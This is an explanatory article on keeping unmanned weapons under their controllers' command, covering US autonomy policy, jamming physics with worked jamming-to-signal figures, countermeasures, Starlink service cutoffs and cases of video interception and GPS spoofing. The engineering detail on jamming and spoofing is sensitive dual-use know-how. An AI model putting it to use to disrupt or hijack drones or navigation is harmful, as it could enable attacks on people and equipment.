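# Remote control and onboard autonomy: keeping unmanned forces obedient

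## What it means for an unmanned weapon to obey

An unmanned weapon is an armed machine with nobody on board, such as a flying drone, a ground robot or a crewless boat. People can steer it from a distance over a command link, which carries orders to the machine and pictures or data back. They can also give it onboard autonomy, meaning sensors and software that let it navigate, follow a target or pick one without help. Many weapons combine the two, and the mix determines whether the weapon's controller (the operator, commander or ruler entitled to command it) can still correct it after launch, and whether anyone else can interfere with it.

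A pilot flies a small first-person-view drone by the picture from its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people behind one such strike in Ukraine, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. If jamming (radio noise that drowns the signal), a hill or distance breaks the pilot's link on the way to a supply truck behind the front, most drones of this kind crash or drift off course. A drone that finishes the attack by itself would still reach the truck despite the jamming. But it would also do so if an ambulance had pulled up alongside in the last half minute, and the pilot, who would have turned away, could not stop it. The commander has to choose between the two drones before launch, without knowing whether there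 will be jamming or an ambulance beside the truck.

### Four tests of obedience

Obedience in a machine is a matter of behavior and implies no will or loyalty. It helps to split it into four tests, because a weapon can pass some and fail others:

- Execution: the machine carries out its orders. The jammed drone fails here.
- Restraint: it does nothing else. A drone that mistakes the ambulance for the truck fails here, and so does one that a decoy has fooled.
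- Recall: it stops when its controller tells it to. Researchers in AI safety use a wider term, corrigibility, for a machine's readiness to let its rightful controllers correct it or switch it off.
- Exclusive control: it takes orders only from its rightful controller.

The four tests don't cover whether the orders are good, so a weapon can pass all of them and still take part in a massacre if its controller orders one.

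American policy already makes a similar division. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that its procedures ensure that weapons function as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow for termination and resist manipulation by an adversary. He feared that a hasty rewrite would weaken them, and that a hostile state might then provoke a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident so that host countries would close their bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could do that by feeding a weapon's sensors false data, without giving it any orders. The weapon would still be under its rightful controller but would fail on restraint.

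Companies, as well as enemies, could violate exclusive control. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump directed the national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer with a hidden off switch would be a second controller and could also stop the weapon from carrying out orders.

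A weapon's results on the tests depend largely on how much contact it keeps with people. In the table, remote control means a person steers and fires the weapon over the link. Supervised autonomy means the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can step in. Full autonomy means nobody can reach the weapon after launch.

| Test | Remote control | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
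|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Only while the link holds | Yes, if the software recognizes the target | Yes, if the software recognizes the target |
| Restraint | As good as the operator's view and judgment | As good as the software, with a person to catch some errors | As good as the software and the limits set before launch |
| Recall | Yes, while the link holds | Yes, while the link holds and the person reacts in time | No |
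| Exclusive control | Whoever captures the link can steer the weapon | Whoever captures the link can halt the weapon and perhaps redirect it | No link to capture; tampering before launch remains possible |

The link that lets the controller recall a weapon also gives an intruder a way in, so it is hard to improve recall or security without weakening the other. Supervised autonomy looks like the best of the three columns, but only while the link works. Once the link fails, the weapon belongs in the right-hand column, unless its designers have given it a default for that case. NSPM-11 is hard to reconcile with that column because it requires all AI in national security to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon out of contact can meet this requirement only if the correction may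 wait until the next launch.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners faced a version of this problem decades earlier. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called it the "always/never" dilemma in his work on civilian control of the US arsenal. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off without it, whether through an accident, a rogue officer or a thief. Measures that serve one of these goals tend to undermine the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a crew from firing without permission, but it also stops a loyal crew from retaliating if an enemy strike destroys the headquarters that holds the code. Handing out the codes in advance would let that crew retaliate, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war on their own. Feaver called control assertive when the power to fire stays at the center and delegative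 when it passes down the ranks.

The "always" half corresponds to execution. The "never" half covers restraint and exclusive control, as well as recall, since an attack that the controller has called off is no longer authorized. On this view, remote control is assertive because the drone needs permission from moment to moment, which jamming blocks. Onboard autonomy is delegation to software instead of to a field officer.

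The analogy with nuclear weapons is limited because drones are used in much larger numbers. A single unauthorized nuclear detonation would be a catastrophe, so nuclear powers have strong reason to accept some loss of readiness to prevent one. A commander of cheap drones can lose many of them to jamming and may therefore see less need to delegate than a nuclear planner who fears a first strike. But large numbers also mean that a low error rate can produce many wrong attacks. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If 200,000 attacked on their own and one in a thousand chose the wrong target, there would be 200 wrong attacks a month. The same error rate would go unnoticed in a small missile arsenal.

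The Pentagon's position on the dilemma is in its directive's definition of "failure", which lists jamming, spoofing (false signals that a receiver takes for genuine ones) and degraded communications among the causes. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch, in a review of the directive with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, objected that never engaging may be exactly right for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

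The review also found that the 2023 text had dropped a phrase from the 2012 original, which listed "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" as an outcome to guard against. A Pentagon official said the phrase was cut for technical accuracy, because the word "control" had caused confusion. The cut is less significant than it looks, because the 2023 directive still calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that interference by unauthorized parties could cause.

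### The American classes, and the loop

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in 2012 (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text was publicly known by early October, so this section relies on the 2023 definitions.

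Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

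An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed so that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before anyone fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to tell how much of a burden the review is in practice, because Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it.

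Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after that person decides it should. With a person on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself, but the person can stop it. With everyone out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security essay, roughly equates "in" with the semi-autonomous class and "on" with the operator-supervised one.

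The American classes of weapon autonomy match obedience only roughly. They measure how much of the target selection is left to a human, which bears on restraint, but they are a poor guide to whether a weapon can be recalled. A fire-and-forget missile is classed as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, yet once a crew has fired it, nobody may be able to call it back.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposed dropping the idea of a loop altogether because, in his view, it suggests a continuous oversight that ordinary weapons never had. His Pentagon office had rewritten the directive, which intentionally omits the words "human in the loop". It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person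 normally controls it directly, but the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can follow. Another is a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target with a vision algorithm and that nobody can overrule after launch. Horowitz sees no difference in principle between this missile and today's radar-guided ones, since an accountable human has authorized the shot in both cases.

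He is right about existing missiles, but they fly so briefly that little can change between the decision and the impact. The longer a weapon searches, the older the human judgment behind its attack becomes, and the more it matters that no one can recall the weapon. Human Rights Watch criticizes the standard on different grounds, arguing that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it.

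In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, a Pentagon official still insisted that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But according to the same report, the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, which would put humans "on" the loop rather than "in" it.

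### How broad is a "specific target group"?

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group of targets as well as a single one, so the classification depends on how broad a group the operator may select. If an operator could select "all tanks in this province", almost any weapon would qualify. An essay in Just Security argues that the Pentagon has left this limit vague. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. According to the essay, these could suggest that "any armored vehicle" is too broad, but the department never makes clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

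The Department of Defense excludes broad categories more firmly than the essay acknowledges. Right after those examples, it adds that neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", counts as a specific target group, so "any armored vehicle" does not qualify.

In an example from a Just Security essay, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. According to the essay, letting the drones hunt for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

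Two passages of the directive support different answers here. If the drones can recognize only the model of tank, they are in effect attacking a type within an area rather than a specific group. But the rule for missiles that lock on after launch is satisfied if tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view. That reasoning could keep the swarm in the semi-autonomous class on empty steppe, where any tank the drones meet is almost certainly from the original formation, but not among several units, some of them perhaps friendly. The updated directive should specify whether the group has to hold together until the attack or only until launch.

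Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue that the choice of target is passing from the drone to the software above it, which merges sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They would therefore redefine "autonomous weapon system" to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. This improves the test of exclusive control, because a drone that faithfully follows its commanding software is only as obedient as that software. But their explanation of the term is too broad. It includes any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could cover a program that only sorts images for a human analyst.

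Sari (2026), in a legal analysis of target selection, cites the definition of lethal autonomous weapons proposed by the chair of the UN expert group on the subject. It covers one or more weapons and any "functionally integrated technological components", if the whole system can find, choose and attack a target without its human operator taking part. The definition therefore includes components of the system that stay on the ground.

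### Why the same machine can change class

The American definitions also overlap, because one depends on capability and the other on intent. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to engage only targets an operator has selected. Read literally, a drone that can select and engage targets alone, but is fielded under orders not to, fits both. The directive resolves the overlap by intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if the military does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not use or modify it beyond that without specific approval.

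Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, according to Just Security. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must still decide whether each attack goes ahead. The drones could plausibly operate as autonomous weapons, but by design and standard procedure they operate as semi-autonomous ones.

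An unmanned weapon's restraint can rest partly on a rule that people follow. People can drop that rule faster than engineers can rebuild the weapon, and outsiders may not notice. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its targets alone. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

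## How jamming cuts the radio link

The command link of a small attack drone has two radio channels, a control channel for the pilot's commands and a video channel for the camera picture. Some models also use signals from navigation satellites such as GPS to work out their position. First-person-view drones can fly without these signals, but drones that fly hundreds of kilometers on a programmed route need them or some substitute.

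Jamming can cut off an operator's picture, controls or both at once, according to GSMinfo's *Дрони на оптоволокні*, an explainer from a Ukrainian technology site. Pilots who lose only the controls may still be able to watch the drone go astray. Those who lose only the picture can still order the drone to turn away, but they will not see an ambulance that would give them reason to do so. Either way, pilots rarely get a second attempt, since the most common drones of this kind are single-use and, as a first-hand account in War on the Rocks describes, fly straight into the target with up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive.

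### Why distance favors the jammer

A jammer does not need to decode a drone's signals, only to transmit strong enough noise on the same frequency. Radio power thins out as it spreads, so in open space a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the transmitter have equal antennas, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver is:

(jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (distance to transmitter ÷ distance to jammer)²

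Both distances are measured from the receiver under attack. Engineers usually state the result in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB means ten times as strong, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times.

Suppose a pilot sends a drone to attack a truck 8.5 km away that carries a 10-watt jammer. The pilot's control transmitter and the drone's video transmitter each use 1 watt.

| Drone's distance from pilot | Drone's distance from jammer | Jamming-to-signal ratio for control, at the drone | Jamming-to-signal ratio for video, at the pilot |
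|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 6.5 km | 0.9 (0 dB) | 0.6 (−3 dB) |
| 3.5 km | 5 km | 4.9 (7 dB) | 1.7 (2 dB) |
| 6.5 km | 2 km | 106 (20 dB) | 5.8 (8 dB) |
| 8 km | 0.5 km | 2,560 (34 dB) | 8.9 (9 dB) |

When the drone is 3.5 km from its pilot, the jamming noise reaching it is about five times as strong as the pilot's signal. Half a kilometer from the jamming truck, the noise is 2,560 times as strong, because the drone is now farther from the pilot and closer to the truck.

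Many control links can still work at a ratio above 1 because they spread each command over a wider band than it needs, in a pattern the receiver knows. The receiver can then recover the command even when the noise is stronger than the signal. If the drone's receiver could tolerate noise a hundred times stronger than the signal, the pilot in the example would lose control when the drone was about 2 km from the truck. Making the pilot's transmitter ten times as powerful would only reduce that distance to about 800 meters.

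A small attack drone may fly at about 60 km/h, according to a Ukrainian soldier cited in Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. At that speed, the pilot in the example would have no control for the last two minutes of the attack.

Video travels from the drone to the pilot, so a jammer on the truck has to overpower the receiver beside the pilot, 8.5 km away. The ratio of jamming to signal at that receiver stays below 10 until the drone arrives. In open space, this could still be enough to spoil the picture, because video carries far more data than control and needs a cleaner signal. But the pilot and the truck are both close to the ground, so the curve of the Earth obstructs the jamming.

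### The radio horizon

At the frequencies drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, which the atmosphere bends slightly downward. Over smooth ground, two antennas can reach each other up to a distance of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) km, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. The limit is 8.2 km for two antennas 1 meter up, so in the example a jammer mounted at that height on the truck could not reach a pilot's antenna at the same height, but a jammer on a tall mast or an aircraft could.

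The same limit applies to the drone. With the pilot's antenna on a 4-meter mast, a drone flying at 100 meters stays in radio view out to 49 km, but one flying at 1 meter stays in view only out to 12 km. At 20 km from the pilot, a drone loses radio view below about 8 meters. It has to descend to hit a truck, so the pilot tends to lose the picture just before impact.

Obstacles on real ground make the problem worse than the formula suggests. A row of 15-meter trees on the pilot's side of the truck blocks the signal to nearly everything behind it below that height. A drone in a steep dive covers the last 15 meters in about a second, so losing the link hardly matters. In a shallow glide that drops 1 meter for every 5 meters forward, the same descent takes over 4 seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h moves about 60 meters.

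Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, write that electronic warfare or terrain often cuts the link in the final few hundred meters. A pilot watching the screen can find it hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

### Jamming satellite navigation

Navigation signals are much easier to jam than a pilot's commands. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. A jammer 20 km from a receiver is a thousand times closer, so with equal power and antennas, its noise arrives a million times stronger.

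Jamming can also disrupt a weapon that has no command link. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, needs no instructions after firing. Kostiuk and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 70% to 6% under Russian jamming at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The figures come from an interview with experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian nonprofit. Kostiuk and colleagues do not explain how accuracy was measured, so the size of the drop is more informative than either number.

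One defense is an antenna with several elements. By combining their signals, the receiver can block nearly everything coming from a jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites overhead. More elements let it block more jammers but make the antenna larger and more expensive. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia has fitted better antennas and processors of this kind, and simple broadband jamming of its navigation receivers has become largely ineffective. Ukrainian crews have had to turn to subtler attacks, including sending false coordinates and corrupted data that overloads the receiver.

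### How many drones does jamming stop?

Published counts differ, partly because most come from units that operate jammers and partly because they measure different things.

The best-known older estimate is a Russian claim that 90% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed. The commander of an anti-drone unit in Russia's Sever V brigade said that "10 out of 100 drones" reach the target, according to The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The headline mentions only electronic warfare, but the commander also blamed differences in altitude. A drone that takes off from low ground with a hill ahead loses contact unless another drone relays the signal from above. The commander's figure is one side's estimate, and it includes failures from both jamming and terrain.

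The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, once put the share of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones "lost" to electronic warfare at 45% over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*. "Lost" usually means that a drone vanished from tracking without a confirmed shootdown, but the category can also include breakdowns and decoys that run out of fuel. The 45% figure is probably out of date. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92% for such drones in May 2026 but doesn't separate out jamming, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe Ukraine's rear-area defenses as moving from electronic warfare toward physical interception because the drones have become harder to jam.

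The more recent figures for the front come from Ukrainian units. The 7th Air Assault Corps claimed to suppress "up to 95%" of enemy drones in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), a post for a day honoring electronic warfare specialists. This is a best case, and the corps did not publish how many drones it faced. The figure can hardly apply to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, since jamming does not affect them.

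In 2026, the 413th "Raid" Regiment reported downing 696 Russian drones in 19 days, or about 37 a day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* lists 646 first-person-view drones and 50 Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that are harder to stop. The total shows that jamming still brings down many drones in 2026, but not what share, because it doesn't include the number that got through.

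The most recent estimate of Ukraine's own losses also does not separate jamming from other causes. Ukrainian officers interviewed by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, estimated that about 10% of long-range strike drones reach well-defended Russian targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Guns and missiles account for an unknown part of the other 90%.

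Small drones remain useful despite high losses. Ukraine uses so many that even if nine in ten failed, tens of thousands would still get through each month, and Kostiuk and colleagues attribute over 70% of frontline casualties in 2025 to drones. Jamming is a stronger argument for autonomy where drones are expensive or pilots are scarce.

### New frequencies, relays and better antennas

The easiest way to counter a jammer is to transmit on frequencies it doesn't cover. In 2023 Ukrainian and Russian pilots mostly used two control bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz (MHz). By 2025, Molloy found, they were using frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz, and neither side's jammers along the front covered the whole range.

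If the truck's 10-watt jammer spread its power evenly over those 900 MHz, only 1/1,800 of it would fall on a control signal half a megahertz wide. The ratio at half a kilometer would drop from 2,560 to about 1.4, which an ordinary control link can survive. So the defenders need either many jammers or a way to find the right frequency first. Kostiuk and colleagues describe crews who listen for the drone's signal and then aim their noise at it. Jammers have also shrunk, from trucks weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kg that soldiers can carry, so units can put them close to what they protect.

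Pilots counter jamming with frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a shared secret order. This requires constant refitting. One of Molloy's interviewees described new circuit boards, software and frequencies within a single year. Low frequencies also need bigger antennas. A quarter-wave antenna is about 8 cm long at 915 MHz and 25 cm at 300 MHz. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian drone trainer described a cat-and-mouse game in which pilots look for momentary gaps in the jamming.

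Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network such as Kyivstar or Vodafone instead of using a dedicated radio link. To jam these drones, defenders also have to disrupt their own side's phone service.

A relay drone shortens the distance the signal must travel to reach the attack drone. In the example, a relay with a 1-watt transmitter could hover 2 km short of the truck. When the attack drone is half a kilometer from the truck, the relay is 1.5 km behind it, and the ratio at the attack drone is 90 instead of 2,560. The ratio at the relay's own receiver is 106 if the jammer covers that frequency too. Both ratios are near the limit of the receivers assumed earlier, but the link might hold. At a height of 100 meters, the relay also has a line of sight over most trees.

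The relay has to stay in the air for the whole attack, high enough to be visible from both ends, and if the enemy shoots it down, every drone that depends on it is cut off. In a mesh network, where each drone passes on the signals of others, losing one matters less. Russia has invested in such networks and in "mothership" drones, which carry smaller attack drones toward the target and can relay their signals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

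Directional antennas concentrate the pilot's transmitter power toward the drone. An antenna that makes the signal ten times stronger has the same effect as raising transmitter power tenfold, and cuts the ratio at half a kilometer to 256. The Mavic, a commercial quadcopter, ordinarily has a range of 3 km. One soldier told Molloy that with modified antennas and signal boosters, his unit flew Mavics 15 km out and back, if they were lucky and met no jamming.

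Someone must keep a directional antenna pointed at the drone, and a stronger signal is easier for the enemy to find. Molloy reports that ground control stations, relay nodes and satellite terminals have become priority targets.

Jammers reveal their positions in the same way. One of Molloy's interviewees said his unit often sends a single drone to destroy the jamming station before sending the rest. Jammers also disrupt friendly radios, so a defender who leaves one on all the time blocks some of its own drones. Kostiuk and colleagues note that commanders may have to coordinate the use of jammers down to platoon level.

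### Satellite links and the people who can switch them off

A satellite terminal on the drone avoids the radio horizon. The terminal points a narrow beam at the sky, so a hill between pilot and drone doesn't block the link, and a jammer on the ground is mostly outside the beam. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, made this affordable. A terminal costs about $300, compared with nearly $1,000 for the cable of a fiber-optic drone with a 30 km range, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.NEWS's *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026).

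Kostiuk and colleagues count exposure to electronic warfare among the weaknesses of commercial satellite services, though Musk, who has an interest in the claim, has called Starlink the only system that "cannot be jammed or blown up". The documented failures with the widest effects were not caused by jamming.

In August 2025 the US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink had a global outage. About two dozen boats lost contact and drifted for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). Starlink problems disrupted several Navy tests, including this one. Wilkins, in *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, quotes the finding that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

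For an hour the boats failed the test of execution completely, but they harmed no one. That is acceptable in a peacetime trial, but in a war an enemy could have attacked the two dozen motionless boats. Backup terminals would not have helped if they connected to the same network.

SpaceX can also withdraw Starlink service deliberately. On February 1, 2026, it blocked Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply routes at longer ranges. Ukrainian users lost service in October.

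On the night of October 14, terminals on Starshield, the military version of the service, began disconnecting when they moved faster than about 160 km/h. A source in Ukraine's defense ministry said SpaceX had set the limit without warning and that some units lost contact at speeds as low as 72 km/h, according to UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026).

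The connection had previously held at around 400 km/h. Centrum.cz's *Rusové dostali volno díky americkému vypínači* (2026), a Czech digest of agency reports, adds that terminals still worked at 180 km/h in the European Union but failed at 161 km/h once they crossed into Ukraine, which makes a technical fault unlikely. One unit flew no operations for three days. On October 24 Ukraine's defense ministry said that both Starlink and Starshield were working at over 400 km/h again, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

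Who gave the order is still disputed. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes it to a White House request, which President Trump denied making. Musk said he had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used commercial Starlink for attacks, in breach of its terms of service. The Indian Express reports that he denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield. Serhii Sternenko, a former adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, rejected Musk's account, saying that since February terminals in Ukraine had worked on the move only if the military had registered them with Starshield.

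The restrictions had a smaller measured effect on air defense than the alarm suggested. Ukraine's interceptor drones largely need Starshield to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Yet Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War calculated a fall in the interception rate only from 77% to about 74% during the restrictions. About 26 in every hundred drones got through instead of 23, an increase of about 13%. Ten days is a short period, and fighter jets can make up some of the difference, at greater cost and risk to their pilots.

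The figure doesn't cover the canceled strikes on Russian supply lines and headquarters, for which there is no comparable count.

Whoever gave the order could decide how fast Ukrainian drones could fly and still respond to their pilots. That in effect made this person a second controller, even though SpaceX did not steer any of the drones.

Ukraine is looking into Eutelsat's OneWeb network and Amazon's satellites as alternatives. The European Union's planned IRIS² constellation is not due to enter service until 2030. A second provider would protect against an outage or a commercial dispute, but would help less against political pressure if both answered to the same government.

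## How a link can be taken over by someone else

An electronic attack on a drone can leave it under nobody's command, which is denial, or put it under an opponent's command, which is takeover. Kyiv's recent defense against jet-powered Shahed drones was denial. Operators inside Russia flew the drones over a mesh radio network, and Ukraine spent several weeks installing antennas and jamming equipment at hundreds of sites across the city to cut the connection, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash reveals details of special operation to protect Kyiv*. The jamming did not let Ukraine steer the drones, but Serhiy Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser who described the operation, wrote that it forced Russia to pause and upgrade them.

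A jammed drone fails the test of execution, and it fails the test of recall until contact returns. It may also fail the test of restraint if it comes down in the wrong place. It still passes the test of exclusive control, because nobody else can give it orders. A drone under enemy command can fail all four tests by abandoning its mission, attacking what its controller would have spared, ignoring the recall and taking orders from the wrong side. Jamming 10 drones deprives the sender of them, while taking them over also forces the sender to defend against them. Pilots usually notice jamming within seconds, but a takeover may look normal until the drone turns around. A weakness that lets an enemy into one drone probably exists in every other drone of the same model.

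Most known intrusions fall short of full takeover. They differ in whether the opponent could decide what to look at, where the drone went, or what it did there.

### Watching the video

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal revealed that militants in Iraq had captured live video from American Predator drones with $26 software. US officials described the militants as Iranian-backed. They exploited an unprotected link, according to the Journal excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber* reported that, according to military officials, the insurgents could not enter the Predator's system or disrupt its video. The crews still controlled the drones, but people on the ground could see what the crews were watching and move away.

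One official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of", according to *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), but The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the Pentagon was only then taking steps to encrypt the video. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos*, Bellovin (2009) cited a CBS report that the Pentagon had known of the weakness for at least ten years.

Interception has become routine in Ukraine. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, intercepts video from Russian drones to check whether its jammers worked. It claims to have detected more than 11,500 drones in a year and neutralized about 7,500, or 65%, according to *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but video from a drone's own camera is better evidence that jamming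 worked than the drone's disappearance from tracking.

### Misleading the navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from radio signals. The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and nothing in them proves where they came from. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, compared them to Monopoly money in testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee in July 2012. When a spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals, the receiver reports a false position, and the autopilot steers the vehicle off course trying to correct it.

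Humphreys and his students had shown this a month earlier at White Sands Missile Range, with the permission of the Department of Homeland Security. Their target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter of a kind police forces used. It was hovering about 15 meters above the ground when the team, on a hilltop half a mile away, sent signals that made it appear to be rising, so the autopilot descended. Just before impact, a safety pilot took manual control and saved the aircraft, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by the university's wireless research group, WNCG.

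Humphreys told Congress that a spoofer could move such a drone in any direction, but the flights he described showed only a descent, which is much easier than guiding a drone to a chosen place. The spoofers never touched the command link, so the pilot could still recall the drone despite having lost exclusive control of it. If the drone had been flying a programmed route out of radio contact, no pilot could have saved it.

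Iran claimed a far more ambitious feat. In December 2011 an RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone operated by the CIA, disappeared and then turned up nearly intact on Iranian television. *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported an unnamed engineer's claim that Iran had taken control of it. According to News Tribune's summary of his account, Iranian specialists began the takeover by jamming the satellite link, which forced the drone onto autopilot, and then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan.

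American officials replied that the drone had lost contact and come down on its own. One told Fox News that the Iranian story was "ludicrous". According to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*, General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said the service knew the cause, Iran had nothing to do with it, and the details would stay secret. But officials could not at first explain how the drone had survived intact, and the Free Beacon cited an unnamed official who pointed to American reports that indicated spoofing.

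Humphreys doubted Iran's claim because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals. American aeronautical engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which measure its own motion and need no outside signal. Iran would have had to get around both, and it has not shown publicly that it did. The claim persists because the US government has refused to publish the cause of the drone's loss.

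#### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

The war in Ukraine has produced many more cases, but in most it is unclear whether anyone chose where the drone would go. Ukrainian long-range drones fly along the Baltic coast toward Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in the region in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). That month one stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia, and a third sent the people of Vilnius into shelters.

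Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said his country's investigations had proved that Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Russia denied it and accused the Baltic states of helping Ukraine's attacks. Finland investigated four Ukrainian drones that came down on its territory in March and April, all carrying explosives. Its police and border guards blamed strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland combined with the weather, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. On that finding, nobody steered the drones to Finland; they lost track of their position because of jamming, and the wind blew them there.

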